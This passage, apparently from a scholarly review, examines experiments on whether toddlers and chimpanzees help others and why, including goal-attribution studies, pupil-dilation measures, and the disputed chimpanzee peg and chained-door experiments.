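Like these three chimpanzees, 14-month-old children hand over an object that someone is reaching for, but Warneken reports that they do not yet help with more demanding problems. In those cases, they may not see the goal, or they may see it but not use it. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, ran five experiments to find out which.

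In the first, 18 toddlers aged 14 months watched a woman reach past one toy to grasp another 6 to 12 times. For example, she might reach past a ball to grasp a bear. The toys then swapped places. Toddlers looked longer when she reached for the ball in the bear's old place than when she reached for the bear in its new place. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so these toddlers had taken her goal to be the bear, not a particular spot on the table.

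In the second experiment, another 18 toddlers of the same age had to act on such a goal. They saw the woman take the same toy three times. Both toys then moved to the toddler's side of a platform, where the woman could neither see nor reach them. She looked puzzled, held out her hand and asked for help. Toddlers handed her something on 72 per cent of trials, so they understood that she wanted an object and were willing to give one. But they did no better than chance at choosing the toy she had been taking. Over four trials, they gave her that toy an average of 1.28 times and the other toy 1.61 times.

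Eighteen two-year-olds did better in the third experiment, which used the same procedure. Over four trials, they gave the right toy an average of about 1.2 more times than the wrong one. Only 10 of the 18 chose correctly the first time they gave anything. The woman thanked them whatever they gave her, so her reactions cannot have taught them the answer.

The fourth experiment tested whether three reaches had been too few for 14-month-olds to remember. Its 18 toddlers saw as many reaches as in the first experiment, and they still gave the two toys about equally often (1.83 and 1.28 times, not a reliable difference).

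In the fifth experiment, with 36 toddlers aged 14 months, the woman could see both toys and reached towards one while asking for help. Toddlers now tended to give her the toy she was reaching for, and 24 of the 36 did so the first time they gave her anything. She reached for the toy she had always taken before with half of the toddlers and for the one she had always passed over with the other half, but this made no detectable difference to their response.

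These results apply only to toddlers who were willing to give, because Hobbs and Spelke excluded those who never handed anything over (13 in the last experiment).

The fifth experiment is also evidence against two motivational explanations of the earlier failures. If toddlers had wanted to see the woman with a new toy, or thought she would like the other toy better, then in the fifth experiment too they should have favoured the toy she had never handled. Hobbs and Spelke conclude that 14-month-olds lack some understanding. The toddlers may not expect a person to keep wanting the same thing once the scene has changed, or they may not grasp that one person can have the goal of furthering another person's goal, which Hobbs and Spelke call a second-order goal.

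Another possibility is that toddlers understand all this but cannot use it when they have to act. Hobbs and Spelke find this less likely, because nothing in the second and fourth experiments competed with the memory of the woman's choice. But they describe a similar gap between looking and acting. Children of two and a half look longer when a ball seems to have rolled through a solid barrier, yet search for it on the wrong side of that barrier. Children may likewise find it easier to notice something odd about a person's action than to plan their own response.

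On any of these explanations, a child can attribute a goal to someone and want to help, yet still fail to help. The experiments also show that successful helping may require very little. As Hobbs and Spelke note, a toddler in the fifth experiment could succeed by reaching for whatever the woman was reaching for. The two-year-olds in the third experiment had to remember something from earlier, but because only one person ever asked them for a toy, they could have remembered that the bear is the toy to take without remembering who takes it. Adding a second woman who always chose the ball would have tested this.

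Some evidence suggests that infants tie goals to particular people. Buresh and Woodward (2007) found that infants who had learned one person's goal did not extend it to a second person. This conflicts with the finding by Kampis and colleagues that 10-month-olds expected a new agent to make the same choice as the previous agent. Neither study required infants to help.

### How the goal might become the child's

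If a child can recognize an adult's goal without acting on it, something else must lead the child to adopt it. One candidate is *goal contagion*, in which recognizing a goal, such as that of an adult reaching for a pencil, leads the child to pursue the same goal. Adults seem to adopt goals this way. When Aarts and colleagues (2004) had people read about a character trying to make money, the readers worked harder to make money.

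The readers, however, worked to make money for themselves, not for the character. A child who caught the aim "get the pencil" in this form should take the pencil and keep it, because the copied aim is now to have the pencil in the child's own hand, but toddlers usually hand it over. Kenward and Gredebäck suggested contagion as an explanation for why infants in their study lifted a ball over a barrier, but they noticed a related problem. If the infants had caught the ball's goal, they should sometimes have re-enacted its movement even when the barrier wasn't what stopped it, and they rarely did.

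*Goal slippage* avoids this difficulty by proposing that the child takes over an outcome rather than copying an aim from the adult's mind. On this view, the child identifies the outcome the adult's movement is heading towards, the pencil ending up in the adult's hand, and represents it as something to be brought about. This representation, G(pencil in her hand, –), is agent-neutral.

The step from seeing to doing relies on the theory of *common coding*, which holds that the brain represents an event one sees in the same format as an event one produces. On this theory, representing the pencil in the other person's hand tends to set off an action that would put it there, and the child pursues this goal like any other goal it has. A child could therefore help quickly, appropriately and without reward, yet never represent the goal as the other person's. If some toddlers help in this way, instrumental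 helping does not always require an other-centred representation.

Slippage also fits what 14-month-olds do. In the experiments by Hobbs and Spelke in which toddlers chose at random, the woman had successfully taken the bear every time, so the toddlers had seen no unfinished reach that they could complete. When she later held out an empty hand, her movement did not indicate a particular outcome. Toddlers chose well only when she was stretching towards a toy in front of them.

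As it stands, though, the theory predicts action in too many cases. People constantly imagine events that they could bring about, and usually do nothing. They sometimes imagine an event in order to prevent it. Something must therefore inhibit slippage. If inhibition takes attention, people who are partly occupied with another task should help more, which would be easier to test with adults than with toddlers. The theory also has to explain how a child picks out the right outcome, since the same movement can lead to many.

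Three other explanations put the motive elsewhere. Children may like joining in what adults do, whatever the result. They may have a preference for seeing actions completed, so that a half-built tower bothers them whoever was building it. Or they may care about the person. The five explanations differ in what they require the child to represent:

| Explanation | What the child represents | What would count against it |
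|---|---|---|
| Goal contagion | An aim, copied as one's own: "get the pencil" | The child gives the pencil away without trying to keep it |
| Goal slippage | An outcome, with no owner | The child stops as soon as the adult no longer wants the outcome |
| Joining in | An activity with the adult, whose goal need not come into it | The child helps when there is no one to interact with |
| Completion | An action as unfinished, with no owner | The child completes actions for some people and not for others |
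| Concern | A person as needing or wanting something | The child is indifferent to whether the person needs help |

Even when a child cares about an adult, the child may not represent the adult's goal in an other-centred way. The child could see the pencil as good for the adult without representing it as the adult's goal, just as a nurse can want a patient to take tablets for her own good when the patient is reluctant to take them.

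### When the adult gives up

An abandoned task is a good test because the outcome is still unachieved but the adult no longer wants it. In *Finish What you Started*, Michael, Green and colleagues gave 34 two-year-olds the chance to continue an adult's action after the adult had either abandoned the goal or reached it. The odds that children would continue were more than twice as high when the adult had abandoned it. Slippage and a preference for completion can each explain this difference, although an unfinished task may also give a child more to do. Concern for the adult does not explain it, since the adult did not want the action continued in either case.

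Two-year-olds do notice, however, when an adult changes his mind. In *Stopping at nothing* (2021), a man stopped before reaching his goal, either because an obstacle interrupted him or because he had given up that goal for another. The 24 children, aged 24 to 30 months, completed his original goal more often when he had been interrupted than when he had abandoned it. A simple preference for completion would not produce that difference, because the original action was unfinished in both cases.

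This suggests that the children kept track of what the man himself wanted. But a child who represents goals without owners could behave the same way if each new goal it sees replaces the last, because the man who gave up had turned to something new. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having a second person still want the original goal after the first has dropped it. An other-centred child should then help each person with a different thing.

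An experiment by Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), which Warneken describes, is harder to explain by what the child sees at the moment of helping. Someone moved a toy from one closed box to another while a man was either away or watching. The man then tried and failed to open the first box. If he had missed the move, toddlers opened the second box, where the toy was. If he had seen it, they were more likely to help him open the first. He did the same thing in both cases, so toddlers must have used something else about him to work out what outcome he wanted. Slippage could still explain why they then acted on that outcome, but it could not by itself explain how they chose between the boxes.

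### Wide pupils

In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) investigated whether a child who sees someone in difficulty needs to help personally, perhaps to get the credit, or is content if anyone helps. They measured children's pupils, because wider pupils indicate greater arousal when the light stays constant.

Hepach and colleagues showed 36 two-year-olds a man stacking cans or drawing a picture until he dropped the last can or the crayon. The children watched him on a screen made to look like the window of a small house. A parent then carried the child into the house, where the same man sat reaching for the object. In one group the parent let go of the child, and 10 of the 12 children helped both times. In the other two groups the parent held the child back. Another adult picked up the object in one of these groups, and nobody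 did in the other. The researchers measured the children's pupils before and after each visit, while the children looked at the same coloured bubbles. Pupils widened by an average of 11 per cent when nobody had helped, and by 4 per cent when either the child or the other adult had.

Hepach and colleagues conclude that children care about the person being helped. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, reply that the cause of a child's arousal can't be inferred from the arousal alone. A child who had taken on the man's goal, or who wanted fallen things picked up, should also calm down once someone had picked up the crayon. A child who had wanted to join in should calm down too, because the chance had gone. Keeping an unresolved scene in mind can also be enough to widen the pupils.

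They are right about contagion and tidiness, but the argument about joining in is weaker. In both groups that could not help, a parent held the child back and carried the child away afterwards, so both groups missed the chance to take part. Only the children who had seen the man go without help stayed aroused. Anyone who attributes this to an interest in joining in would have to explain why missing out is less frustrating when someone else takes the child's place. Many toddlers would find that more frustrating.

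The experiment also bears on what children want to see completed. When the man got his can or crayon back, he looked at it and moved away, leaving the tower or picture unfinished. Children calmed down anyway, so if they wanted something completed, it was his reach for the object and not the tower or picture. Hepach and colleagues argue against any such preference on other grounds. Toddlers of 18 and 25 months are more likely to help people they feel sorry for (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2013, *A New Look at Children's Prosocial Motivation*), whereas an unfinished action should bother them equally whoever began it. This shows that sympathy contributes to helping, but a child could both feel sorry for people and dislike unfinished actions.

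*Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (2016), by Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, found that children whose pupils had widened more were faster to help. In a second experiment, with 64 children, arousal rose when they saw one adult respond to another's need in the wrong way, but not in a comparable scene without people. This is evidence against the idea that children simply like order, but not against slippage, because the man who needed help was given a different object from the one he was reaching for.

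Pletti and colleagues point out that only half of the twelve objects on the floor had anything to do with the adult's activity. Wide pupils predicted how soon a child would pick something up, but not whether the adult needed it, and many children carried on with the irrelevant objects after returning all the relevant ones. This looks more like playing a game with the adult than meeting a need. Still, a child who is eager to help but unsure what the adult wants might also hand over everything.

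Children do sometimes care who helps. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) led two- and three-year-olds to believe that they had spilled water on an adult's things. The children's pupils then stayed wider if another adult handed over a towel before they could. Hepach and colleagues interpret this as guilt, while Pletti and colleagues think it contradicts the idea that the children's motive is purely about the other person. Both could be right, since guilt is partly about oneself and partly about the person one has harmed.

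Similarly, children whom an adult had earlier helped stayed aroused unless they could help that adult themselves. When a different adult needed help, their arousal fell no matter who helped, as in the original finding. The children were distinguishing between two adults with the same problem, which they could not have done if they had represented only an outcome to be brought about. But they may have identified their benefactor as a person to repay without representing the goal as hers.

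### Need, and help that children undo

If concern drives early helping, children should prefer to help whoever needs it more. Paulus tested this with 50 children aged about a year and a half and 51 aged about three and a half. Two adults wanted the same thing, but only one needed it. In one task, each adult had a xylophone and both reached for a drumstick that had fallen between them, but one had other drumsticks close by. The adults kept their expressions and words alike so that children could not simply respond to whoever seemed keener.

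Only the older children favoured the adult in need. By itself this suggests that helping comes to depend on need only some time after the second birthday, but the younger children may have shown no preference for other reasons. Only 20 of them helped in any of the six tasks, compared with 38 of the older children, and a preference is hard to detect in children who rarely help. The task was also demanding, because a child had to notice the spare drumsticks and realise that they made the fallen one unnecessary. An 18-month-old might care about a person who lacks something and still not work this out.

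Effort can also keep children from helping. Radovanovic, Solby and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers' Helping Behavior Is Affected by the Effortful Costs*, varied how hard 48 Canadian children aged 21 to 36 months had to push, lift or think in order to help, and found that effort affected their helping. Warneken, however, describes toddlers who repeatedly climbed over obstacles or left an enjoyable game to help. Material rewards did not make 18-month-olds help more, and slightly older children who had received rewards helped less once the rewards stopped. These findings make it unlikely that toddlers help for material gain. They do not show whether toddlers help because of concern, slippage or a liking for joint activity, since none of these depends on a reward.

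Children's behaviour at home is the best evidence that they are interested in joining in. Besides the parents' reports of unfolded laundry, Paulus cites observations by Carpendale and colleagues of infants who put laundry into a box and soon took it out again. An infant who cared about getting the laundry done, had taken over the parent's goal, or disliked unfinished jobs would not do this. But an infant who enjoys handling laundry beside a parent may enjoy taking it out as much as putting it in.

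An experiment by Barragan and Dweck (2014) supports the same explanation. Toddlers who had rolled a ball back and forth with an adult helped that adult more than toddlers who had played with a ball alongside the adult. Yet 18-month-olds have helped as readily when the adult was out of the room as when the adult was present. Perhaps they felt that they were still doing something together, but an explanation that applies whether or not the partner is there is difficult to test.

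In an account Paulus developed with Audun Dahl, the motive for helping changes with age. Helping begins as an interest in other people's activities or in seeing actions fulfilled. Concern for others emerges by the end of the second year, and by three or four children also think about whether they ought to help. This fits the change in who gets the drumstick, and it explains how undone laundry and sympathetic helping can both be typical of early childhood. It also allows for a child having several motives in the same afternoon. A child may need only slippage to hand back a crayon, but has to compare people to choose between two who both want one.

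### Watching others help

Infants see a lot of helping before they can help much themselves. In a scene researchers often use, a lion puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and a dog puppet opens it. Adults see at once that the dog is helping. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, ask what infants would have to represent to see the same thing.

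On the adult concept of helping, they argue, the dog acts to make the lion better off, by making what the lion is doing easier or more rewarding. The dog's goal therefore includes the lion's goal, because the dog wants the lion's pursuit of the toy to go better. An observer also has to compare how the lion fares with help to how it would have fared without it.

Infants might instead understand helping more simply, as *enabling*, so that the dog's goal is to make possible what the lion could not do alone. The dog's goal still includes the lion's, but the infant need only distinguish success from failure, not more effort from less. Alternatively, infants could see a *joint action*, in which the dog and the lion are getting the toy together. The two then share one goal, and the infant need not represent it as belonging to the lion in particular.

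Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues propose ways to tell these three concepts apart. An infant who interprets the scene as a joint action should not be surprised if the dog takes the toy out of the box for itself, and should have no preference between the dog and the lion when offered both. An infant who interprets it as enabling should not recognise help that only makes a possible task easier. Experimenters have mostly shown infants characters who fail outright before help arrives, so most existing results are compatible with all three concepts. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* directly tested whether 12-month-olds have the adult concept, but the results were inconclusive.

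Some results suggest that infants know whose goal is whose. In an experiment that Hobbs and Spelke describe, 10-month-olds watched a character repeatedly choose one of two objects. Barriers then blocked both objects, and two other characters each raised a different barrier. Infants preferred the one who raised the barrier to the chosen object, but only if both of them had been present to see the first character choose. The infants apparently remembered the first character's goal when nothing on the stage still indicated it, which 14-month-olds failed to do when they had to hand over a toy. Hobbs and Spelke offer a simpler interpretation, in which infants expect friendly characters to converge on the same actions and like those who do.

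The evidence that infants prefer helpers is mixed, though the finding is famous. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues list three replication attempts that found the preference, one of them only at 15 to 18 months, and seven that did not. Studies usually measure the preference by which puppet an infant reaches for, which doesn't separate understanding what a helper did from wanting to be near one.

Older infants may be sensitive to need as spectators before they act on it. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024), by Woo, Liu and colleagues, 16-month-olds preferred a character who helped whichever of two others had the harder task, or was weaker at the same task. These infants were younger than the children who ignored need in the drumstick experiment, but they could see the puppets' effort, whereas the children had to interpret the adults' spare drumsticks. Spectators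 also do not have to approach a stranger or interrupt what they are doing, so Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues warn against inferring what infants understand from how readily they help. They call the spectator's view "allocentric", meaning that the infant is not involved. An uninvolved infant may still represent the lion's goal as the lion's, as a goal the two characters share, or as nobody's.

### Whose children

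Most of these children grew up in Western towns and cities. Hobbs and Spelke recruited around Boston, Paulus in a large European city, and the families in his study and in *Finish What you Started* were mostly white and middle-class. This matters because toddlers may learn to help from the adults around them. Warneken doubts that they do, arguing that children of 14 to 18 months have had little opportunity to be rewarded for helping, and that they help in unfamiliar tasks and when their parents are out of the room. But Dahl (2015) found in two American samples that families commonly encourage children aged 11 to 25 months to help and praise them for it. A child used to this may expect approval from an unfamiliar adult too.

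Tests of whether children will walk up to a stranger and hand over a crayon are hard to compare across cultures, because shyness may differ as much as concern. *The Development of Prosocial Attention Across Two Cultures* avoids part of this problem by having children only watch. Half of them saw an adult reach for an object while a second adult either solved the problem or didn't, and half saw objects follow the same paths with nobody there. The study measured where children looked and how their pupils changed, so a child could respond to the adult's need without acting on it. Such designs can show whether children notice need in the same way, but not whether they learn the same things about when to help. The ages at which Western children begin to help with particular tasks may therefore be a poor guide to when children begin to help in places where adults expect toddlers to do real work.

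## Whether chimpanzees help: the experiments for and against

The three chimpanzees that fetched things for a caretaker had grown up among people and were helping a person, but the third premise of the argument is about whether chimpanzees help each other. When Warneken and Tomasello published their results in 2006, experiments with pairs of chimpanzees suggested that chimpanzees don't.

### Free food for a neighbour

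In those experiments, a chimpanzee could feed a neighbour without giving up any food itself. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual apparatus, which has two movable shelves. The chimpanzee can pull either shelf within reach. One holds food for the puller only, and the other holds the same food plus a portion for the chimpanzee next door. A chimpanzee that cares about its neighbour should prefer the second shelf, and prefer it more strongly when the neighbour is there than when the next cage is empty. If its preference is the same in both cases, it may just like pulling the fuller shelf.

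Silk and colleagues (2005), Jensen and colleagues (2006), and Vonk and colleagues (2008) all found no such preference. This was surprising, because chimpanzees cooperate in more ways than most other primates. Wild adult males groom one another, hunt together and jointly defend the borders of their range.

*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* argues that these tests measure generosity rather than helping. The chooser is preoccupied with its own food, and the neighbour is not trying and failing to do anything, so the chooser has no unachieved goal to notice beyond chimpanzees' general desire for food. This is mostly right, although some neighbours in the experiment by Vonk and colleagues did reach for the food, and this made no difference to the choosers' behaviour.

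The choice may also be hard for chimpanzees to understand. According to Melis's review *The Evolutionary Roots of Prosociality* (2017), critics have pointed out that the chimpanzee has to attend to four dishes at once, and that in some experiments it never showed that it understood the apparatus. Children aged two to five did not prefer the generous option either, but children did favour their partner when they got nothing themselves whichever option they chose. Jensen's team had also given chimpanzees this simpler choice, and they were still indifferent, so the difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain all the negative results.

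Horner and colleagues (2011) did find that chimpanzees exchanging coloured tokens for food tended to choose the colour that also fed a partner. They were least generous to partners who begged, so they were unlikely to be giving in to pressure. However, the food came in wrappers, and the chimpanzees may just have learned to like the sound of unwrapping.

### A stick, a climb and a chained door

Warneken's team tested chimpanzees with someone who was visibly failing at something, at Ngamba Island, a sanctuary in Uganda where chimpanzees orphaned by the bushmeat trade roam a forest by day and sleep indoors. The 36 chimpanzees in the stick experiment were 3 to 20 years old, and the man who needed the stick had never fed or tested them. Each trial began when a second experimenter wrestled the stick away from him and left it where only the chimpanzee could get it. The man then either reached through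 the bars or just looked at the stick, with or without a piece of banana as a reward. Nine chimpanzees were tested in each of the four combinations, with ten trials per chimpanzee. The 36 infants saw a woman lose her pen in much the same way, and their reward was a toy cube for a game they liked.

Chimpanzees and infants both handed over the object more often when the experimenter reached for it, and rewards made no difference to either group. When the experimenter reached, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 infants helped at least once. The infants needed less prompting. On average, 77 per cent of their helpful acts came in the first 30 seconds, before the experimenter called their names or looked back and forth between them and the object, compared with 47 per cent of the chimpanzees'.

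When nobody was around, chimpanzees took the stick in 39 of 72 trials but put it back outside the bars only five times, so an interest in sticks does not explain these results. A habit of handing things to people is a better alternative explanation, since keepers may have rewarded the chimpanzees for it. Rewards made no difference in the experiment, but this does not rule out a habit, because animals rewarded only now and then often keep doing something long after the rewards stop. The infants may have had a similar habit, since families often praise children of that age for helping.

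The team later retested the 18 chimpanzees and 22 infants who had helped at least once. The chimpanzees now had to climb into a passage 2.5 metres up to fetch the stick, and the infants had to get over an obstacle. Both groups still helped without a reward, but they helped about as much when the experimenter did not reach for the object. The chimpanzees who had helped most before also tended to help most this time (a correlation of 0.79).

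The researchers suggest that the chimpanzees remembered from the first experiment that the experimenter wanted the object. If so, they could represent a person's goal even when the person's movements no longer indicated it, which 14-month-olds failed to do when they had to choose a toy for someone. But chimpanzees that had merely learned a routine with the stick would behave the same way. The routine would have to depend on someone being there, since chimpanzees who were alone moved the stick down to the hallway in only 4 of 36 trials.

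In the third experiment, the recipient was another chimpanzee. It could see food in a side room, but a chain held the door shut. The potential helper, in a separate room, could release the chain by removing a peg, but could neither reach nor see the food. In the control condition, the food was behind a different door that neither chimpanzee could open, so releasing the chain did not help the recipient reach it. Nine potential helpers had five trials in each condition. Their partners were unrelated to them and never had the chance to help them in return in the same task.

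In the first two trials, the helpers released the chain 67 per cent of the time when doing so was useful and 56 per cent when it was not. By the last two trials, the figures were 89 and 39 per cent. Eight of the nine chimpanzees helped in several trials, and none begged for a share of the food afterwards.

The change over time is the most persuasive part of this result. If the chimpanzees had only been curious about the peg, they should have lost interest in both conditions, but they became more likely to remove it when it helped. The overall difference is less secure, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

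The experimenters also could not tell recipients what to do. In 47 per cent of control trials, the recipient at some point left the door with food behind it and approached the chained door. Helpers were more likely to release the chain when this happened. They may have thought the recipient now wanted to go through that door, or the recipient's activity there may have drawn their attention to the chain.

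Joan Silk, who had led the 2005 food experiment, called these "wonderful experiments" and a real challenge to earlier findings, according to Science News' *Ape Aid*. In *With a Little Help from a Friend*, de Waal (2007) considered it an important strength that all three pointed in the same direction. Some researchers worked on studies with opposing results. Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello were both on Warneken's team and had been on Jensen's team a year earlier, when it found indifference.

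### Partners who make a noise

Melis, Warneken and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items*, found that chimpanzees help others get food as well as other items, as long as the helper cannot get the food itself. The chimpanzees first learned to remove a peg to deliver a reward to themselves. In the test, another chimpanzee was in the place where the reward arrived, and the chimpanzee at the peg delivered both food and non-food items. Helping depended most on whether the recipient tried to get the item or attract the helper's attention.

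In some trials, the recipient could noisily rattle a chain attached to the apparatus. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues point out that when the recipient could not rattle the chain, helpers delivered the reward no more often than when the recipient was in a room where it could not get the reward. The recipient's opportunity to benefit therefore made no detectable difference by itself.

The noise may have shown the helper what its partner wanted. It may also have drawn the helper to the apparatus, an effect called stimulus enhancement. Once there, the helper might remove the peg because doing so had previously earned it food. To test this, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues suggest making the apparatus equally noticeable when the partner cannot receive anything. A chimpanzee that is trying to help should then leave the peg alone.

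In *Reply to 'Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct'*, Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018) reanalysed the 2010 data, which Jensen and Call had helped to collect. They found that potential helpers approached the peg more often when the recipient was active, but that once there, they were no more likely to release it. This is what stimulus enhancement predicts. However, the comparison at the peg involved only ten chimpanzees, four of whom showed no difference. The result could have been statistically significant only if all of the other six had released the peg more often for an active recipient, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

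Chimpanzees may care about others even if they help only in response to signals. Melis compares them to people who donate after a disaster because of a fundraising campaign, and who may still want to help. Chimpanzees look at others' faces less than bonobos do, and may need a signal to notice that something is wrong. There is also some evidence that they help unprompted. In *Chimpanzee helping in collaborative and noncollaborative contexts*, Greenberg, Hamann and colleagues (2010) report that chimpanzees often helped a partner get food in a pulling task without solicitation, when past experience made it clear that the partner wanted the food.

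### One peg, two outcomes

In 2016, Jensen, Tennie and Call published an experiment designed to distinguish helping from attraction to the apparatus. They also worked at Ngamba, with chimpanzees from the group that had helped in earlier studies. A recipient could get peanuts out of a transparent box by shaking it with a chain. A cord ran from the box across a two-metre corridor to a peg in the room of another chimpanzee, the actor.

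For six actors (the *opening* group), the cord stopped the box from moving, and removing the peg freed it so that the recipient could shake out the nuts. For seven others (the *locking* group), the box already worked, and removing the peg locked it. A helpful chimpanzee should remove the peg in the opening group and leave it in place in the locking group, while a spiteful one should do the opposite. A chimpanzee attracted by the rattling box, or by the peg itself, should remove the peg equally often in both groups.

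Most earlier experimenters had let chimpanzees operate the apparatus for themselves before testing them with a partner, which might have taught the animals to expect food. In this experiment, actors had no such training and were given 16 trials to see what the peg did for someone else. At first, the opening group released it in 83 per cent of trials and the locking group in 86 per cent. Both rates then fell steeply, with a brief recovery at the start of each session. Animals typically show this pattern when an action stops bringing them a reward. Over the whole experiment, the groups did not differ significantly.

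The researchers then trained the actors by letting them use the peg and the box themselves. Two chimpanzees in the locking group did not complete the training, which left six openers and five lockers. When these actors could walk round to the box and collect the nuts, the openers released the peg in 96 per cent of trials and the lockers never did. But when the way round was closed and a partner was at the box, both groups rarely released the peg, about as rarely as when the partner was in a third room and could not get to the box. Jensen, Tennie and Call concluded that chimpanzees understood what the peg did and were indifferent to its effect on others.

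### What the peg experiment can show

The untrained actors' behaviour is weak evidence of either helpfulness or spite, because the actors had not understood the apparatus. After the 16 trials, the researchers tested their understanding by letting them go round to the nuts themselves. The openers released the peg in only 25 per cent of these trials, though they needed to release it to get the nuts. The lockers released it in 61 per cent, which stopped them from getting the nuts. In their 2018 reply, the researchers accept that the actors may not have understood the apparatus, but suggest that they may have failed to learn because they weren't motivated to.

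In this part of the experiment, chimpanzees who did not know they were helping still "helped" in 83 per cent of early trials, so a high rate of releasing something does not show an intention to help. This concern applies less to the chained door, where the helpers had already learned how the mechanism worked and distinguished between useful and useless releases.

The groups were also very small, with six animals in one and seven in the other. An experiment of that size has a four in five chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large for behaviour. *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct* (Melis, Engelmann and Warneken, 2018) combined six earlier experiments and found that signs of need increased helping by 0.73 standard deviations on average. The peg experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a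 difference of that size. The two groups' initial rates were nearly identical, which is some evidence against a large effect but does not rule out a moderate one.

Melis, Engelmann and Warneken also doubt that the lockers understood the peg after training. The box was already working when the lockers first encountered it, so they could have learned to ignore the peg without learning what it did. If so, only the six openers provide usable evidence. Jensen and colleagues reply that the lockers released the peg in most of their early training trials and later stopped, so they had learned something about it. This is fair, but a chimpanzee could learn to leave the peg alone without understanding that releasing it would stop a partner from eating.

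The two sides also disagree about whether the actors could see that anyone needed help. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken object that the nuts fell into an opaque trough, whereas Jensen and colleagues reply that the box was transparent. Both descriptions are accurate. An actor could see nuts in the box but might not see whether any reached the recipient, and a chimpanzee shaking a box looks much the same whether or not nuts are coming out. The need was easier to see in the chained-door experiment, where the actor could see a chimpanzee trying to get through a door that would not open.

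Recipients in the peg experiment sometimes called, clapped or stamped. Jensen and colleagues state that openers released the peg less often after such signals, but the average release rates they give are higher with a signal (9 per cent) than without (6 per cent). The safer conclusion is that the signals had no clear effect.

Stimulus enhancement does not explain everything in this experiment either. If a shaking box attracts actors to the peg, they should have released it more often when the partner was at the box than when the partner was in the third room, but they did not. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the actors had learned by then that the shaking brought them nothing and had lost interest. This is plausible, but it means the second part of the experiment cannot confirm that stimulus enhancement caused the earlier releases.

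Six chimpanzees knew how to give a partner access to nuts. They used this knowledge almost every time they could eat the nuts themselves, but rarely for the partner. This is the most informative result, and it is simpler than the comparison between the groups. If chimpanzees do help, the best available explanation for it is that these six did not notice the partner's difficulty.

### Evidence against a mere attraction

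Melis, Engelmann and Warneken tested stimulus enhancement directly, using videos of the chained-door experiment. They rated how much the chain moved in 37 trials and found that helpers were, if anything, less likely to release it when it moved more. But this does not settle the question because, as they point out, a recipient who gets no help will pull harder. That would produce a negative correlation even if the first few tugs had drawn the helper's attention to the chain.

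Experiments with objects out of the recipient's reach are better evidence. The recipient cannot touch the stick, so the helper is not responding to an object that someone is handling. An outstretched arm can still draw attention to the stick, so this does not remove any possibility of stimulus enhancement, as Melis, Engelmann and Warneken think it does. However, attention alone would explain only why a chimpanzee picks up the stick, not why it then passes the stick out through the bars. Chimpanzees who picked it up when nobody was there seldom did that. An explanation that involves no wish to help would also have to assume that chimpanzees have a habit of giving things to people.

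Such a habit is less likely to explain why chimpanzees give things to other chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request* (Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka, 2009), chimpanzees could pass tools to a partner in the next booth. Yamamoto and colleagues later found that helpers tended to choose the tool their partner needed. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken also cite several studies in which chimpanzees gave more help to those who had helped them before. An attraction to the apparatus should not depend on who the partner is. But chimpanzees might favor past helpers to repay them, so this preference is better evidence that they mean to benefit their partners than that they do so for the partners' sake.

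The average effect of 0.73 is also less solid than six experiments might suggest. Of the 89 participants that Melis, Engelmann and Warneken counted, 77 came from experiments at Ngamba, and at least 18 of these were the same chimpanzees counted twice. The 2016 peg experiment also took place there. The dispute about whether chimpanzees help is therefore largely about how to interpret the behaviour of chimpanzees at one sanctuary. Both sides also expect signalling to have an effect, since a signal can both reveal a need and draw attention to an object.

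### Keeping the tools

*Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* (Nolte and Call, 2021) compared six chimpanzees and six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo, using the same equipment for both species. Each ape was tested in two pairs, as the helper in one and the receiver in the other. Each had an apparatus that released grapes when the ape inserted the right tool, which was a stick for one design and a plastic block for the other. In the test trials only the helper had tools, but it could pass them through the mesh between the cages.

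In the helping task, the helper could get its own grapes whether or not the receiver got any. In the cooperation task, the grapes came out only if both apes used a tool, so a helper that kept all the tools got nothing. In each task, each pair had 24 trials in which the receiver lacked a tool. Pairs that passed a tool in the cooperation task then repeated the helping task.

The chimpanzees passed a tool only twice in the study, both times from mother to daughter in the helping task. All four female pairs of bonobos sometimes passed tools when the helper gained nothing, and did so consistently when the helper stood to gain. The two male-female pairs did not pass tools in either case. The species difference may partly reflect which animals were available, because there were four female pairs of bonobos but only two of chimpanzees.

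Indifference can't easily explain why the chimpanzees failed the cooperation task, because even a completely selfish chimpanzee should have passed the tool, which was the only way to get its own grapes. Nolte and Call confirmed that the helpers knew both sides of the apparatus had to be operated. The receivers' behaviour did not explain the failure either, since chimpanzees did not differ significantly from bonobos in how often they reached through the mesh. Perhaps the chimpanzees did not see that a partner could operate the other side, or could not bring themselves to let go of a tool. Either problem could also make a chimpanzee fail the helping task, however much it cared about its partner.

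Other results make it hard to say that bonobos are generally more helpful than chimpanzees. According to Melis, chimpanzees hand over objects that others are reaching for, while bonobos do not. Bonobos, however, are more willing to help with food. *Bonobos voluntarily hand food to others* (Krupenye and colleagues, 2018) reports that bonobos gave food away, which chimpanzees seldom do in experiments. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues review another comparison, in which chimpanzees were more generous than bonobos when a whole group had access to food. Which species helps more seems to depend on what they can give and to whom.

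### Insects on a brother's wound

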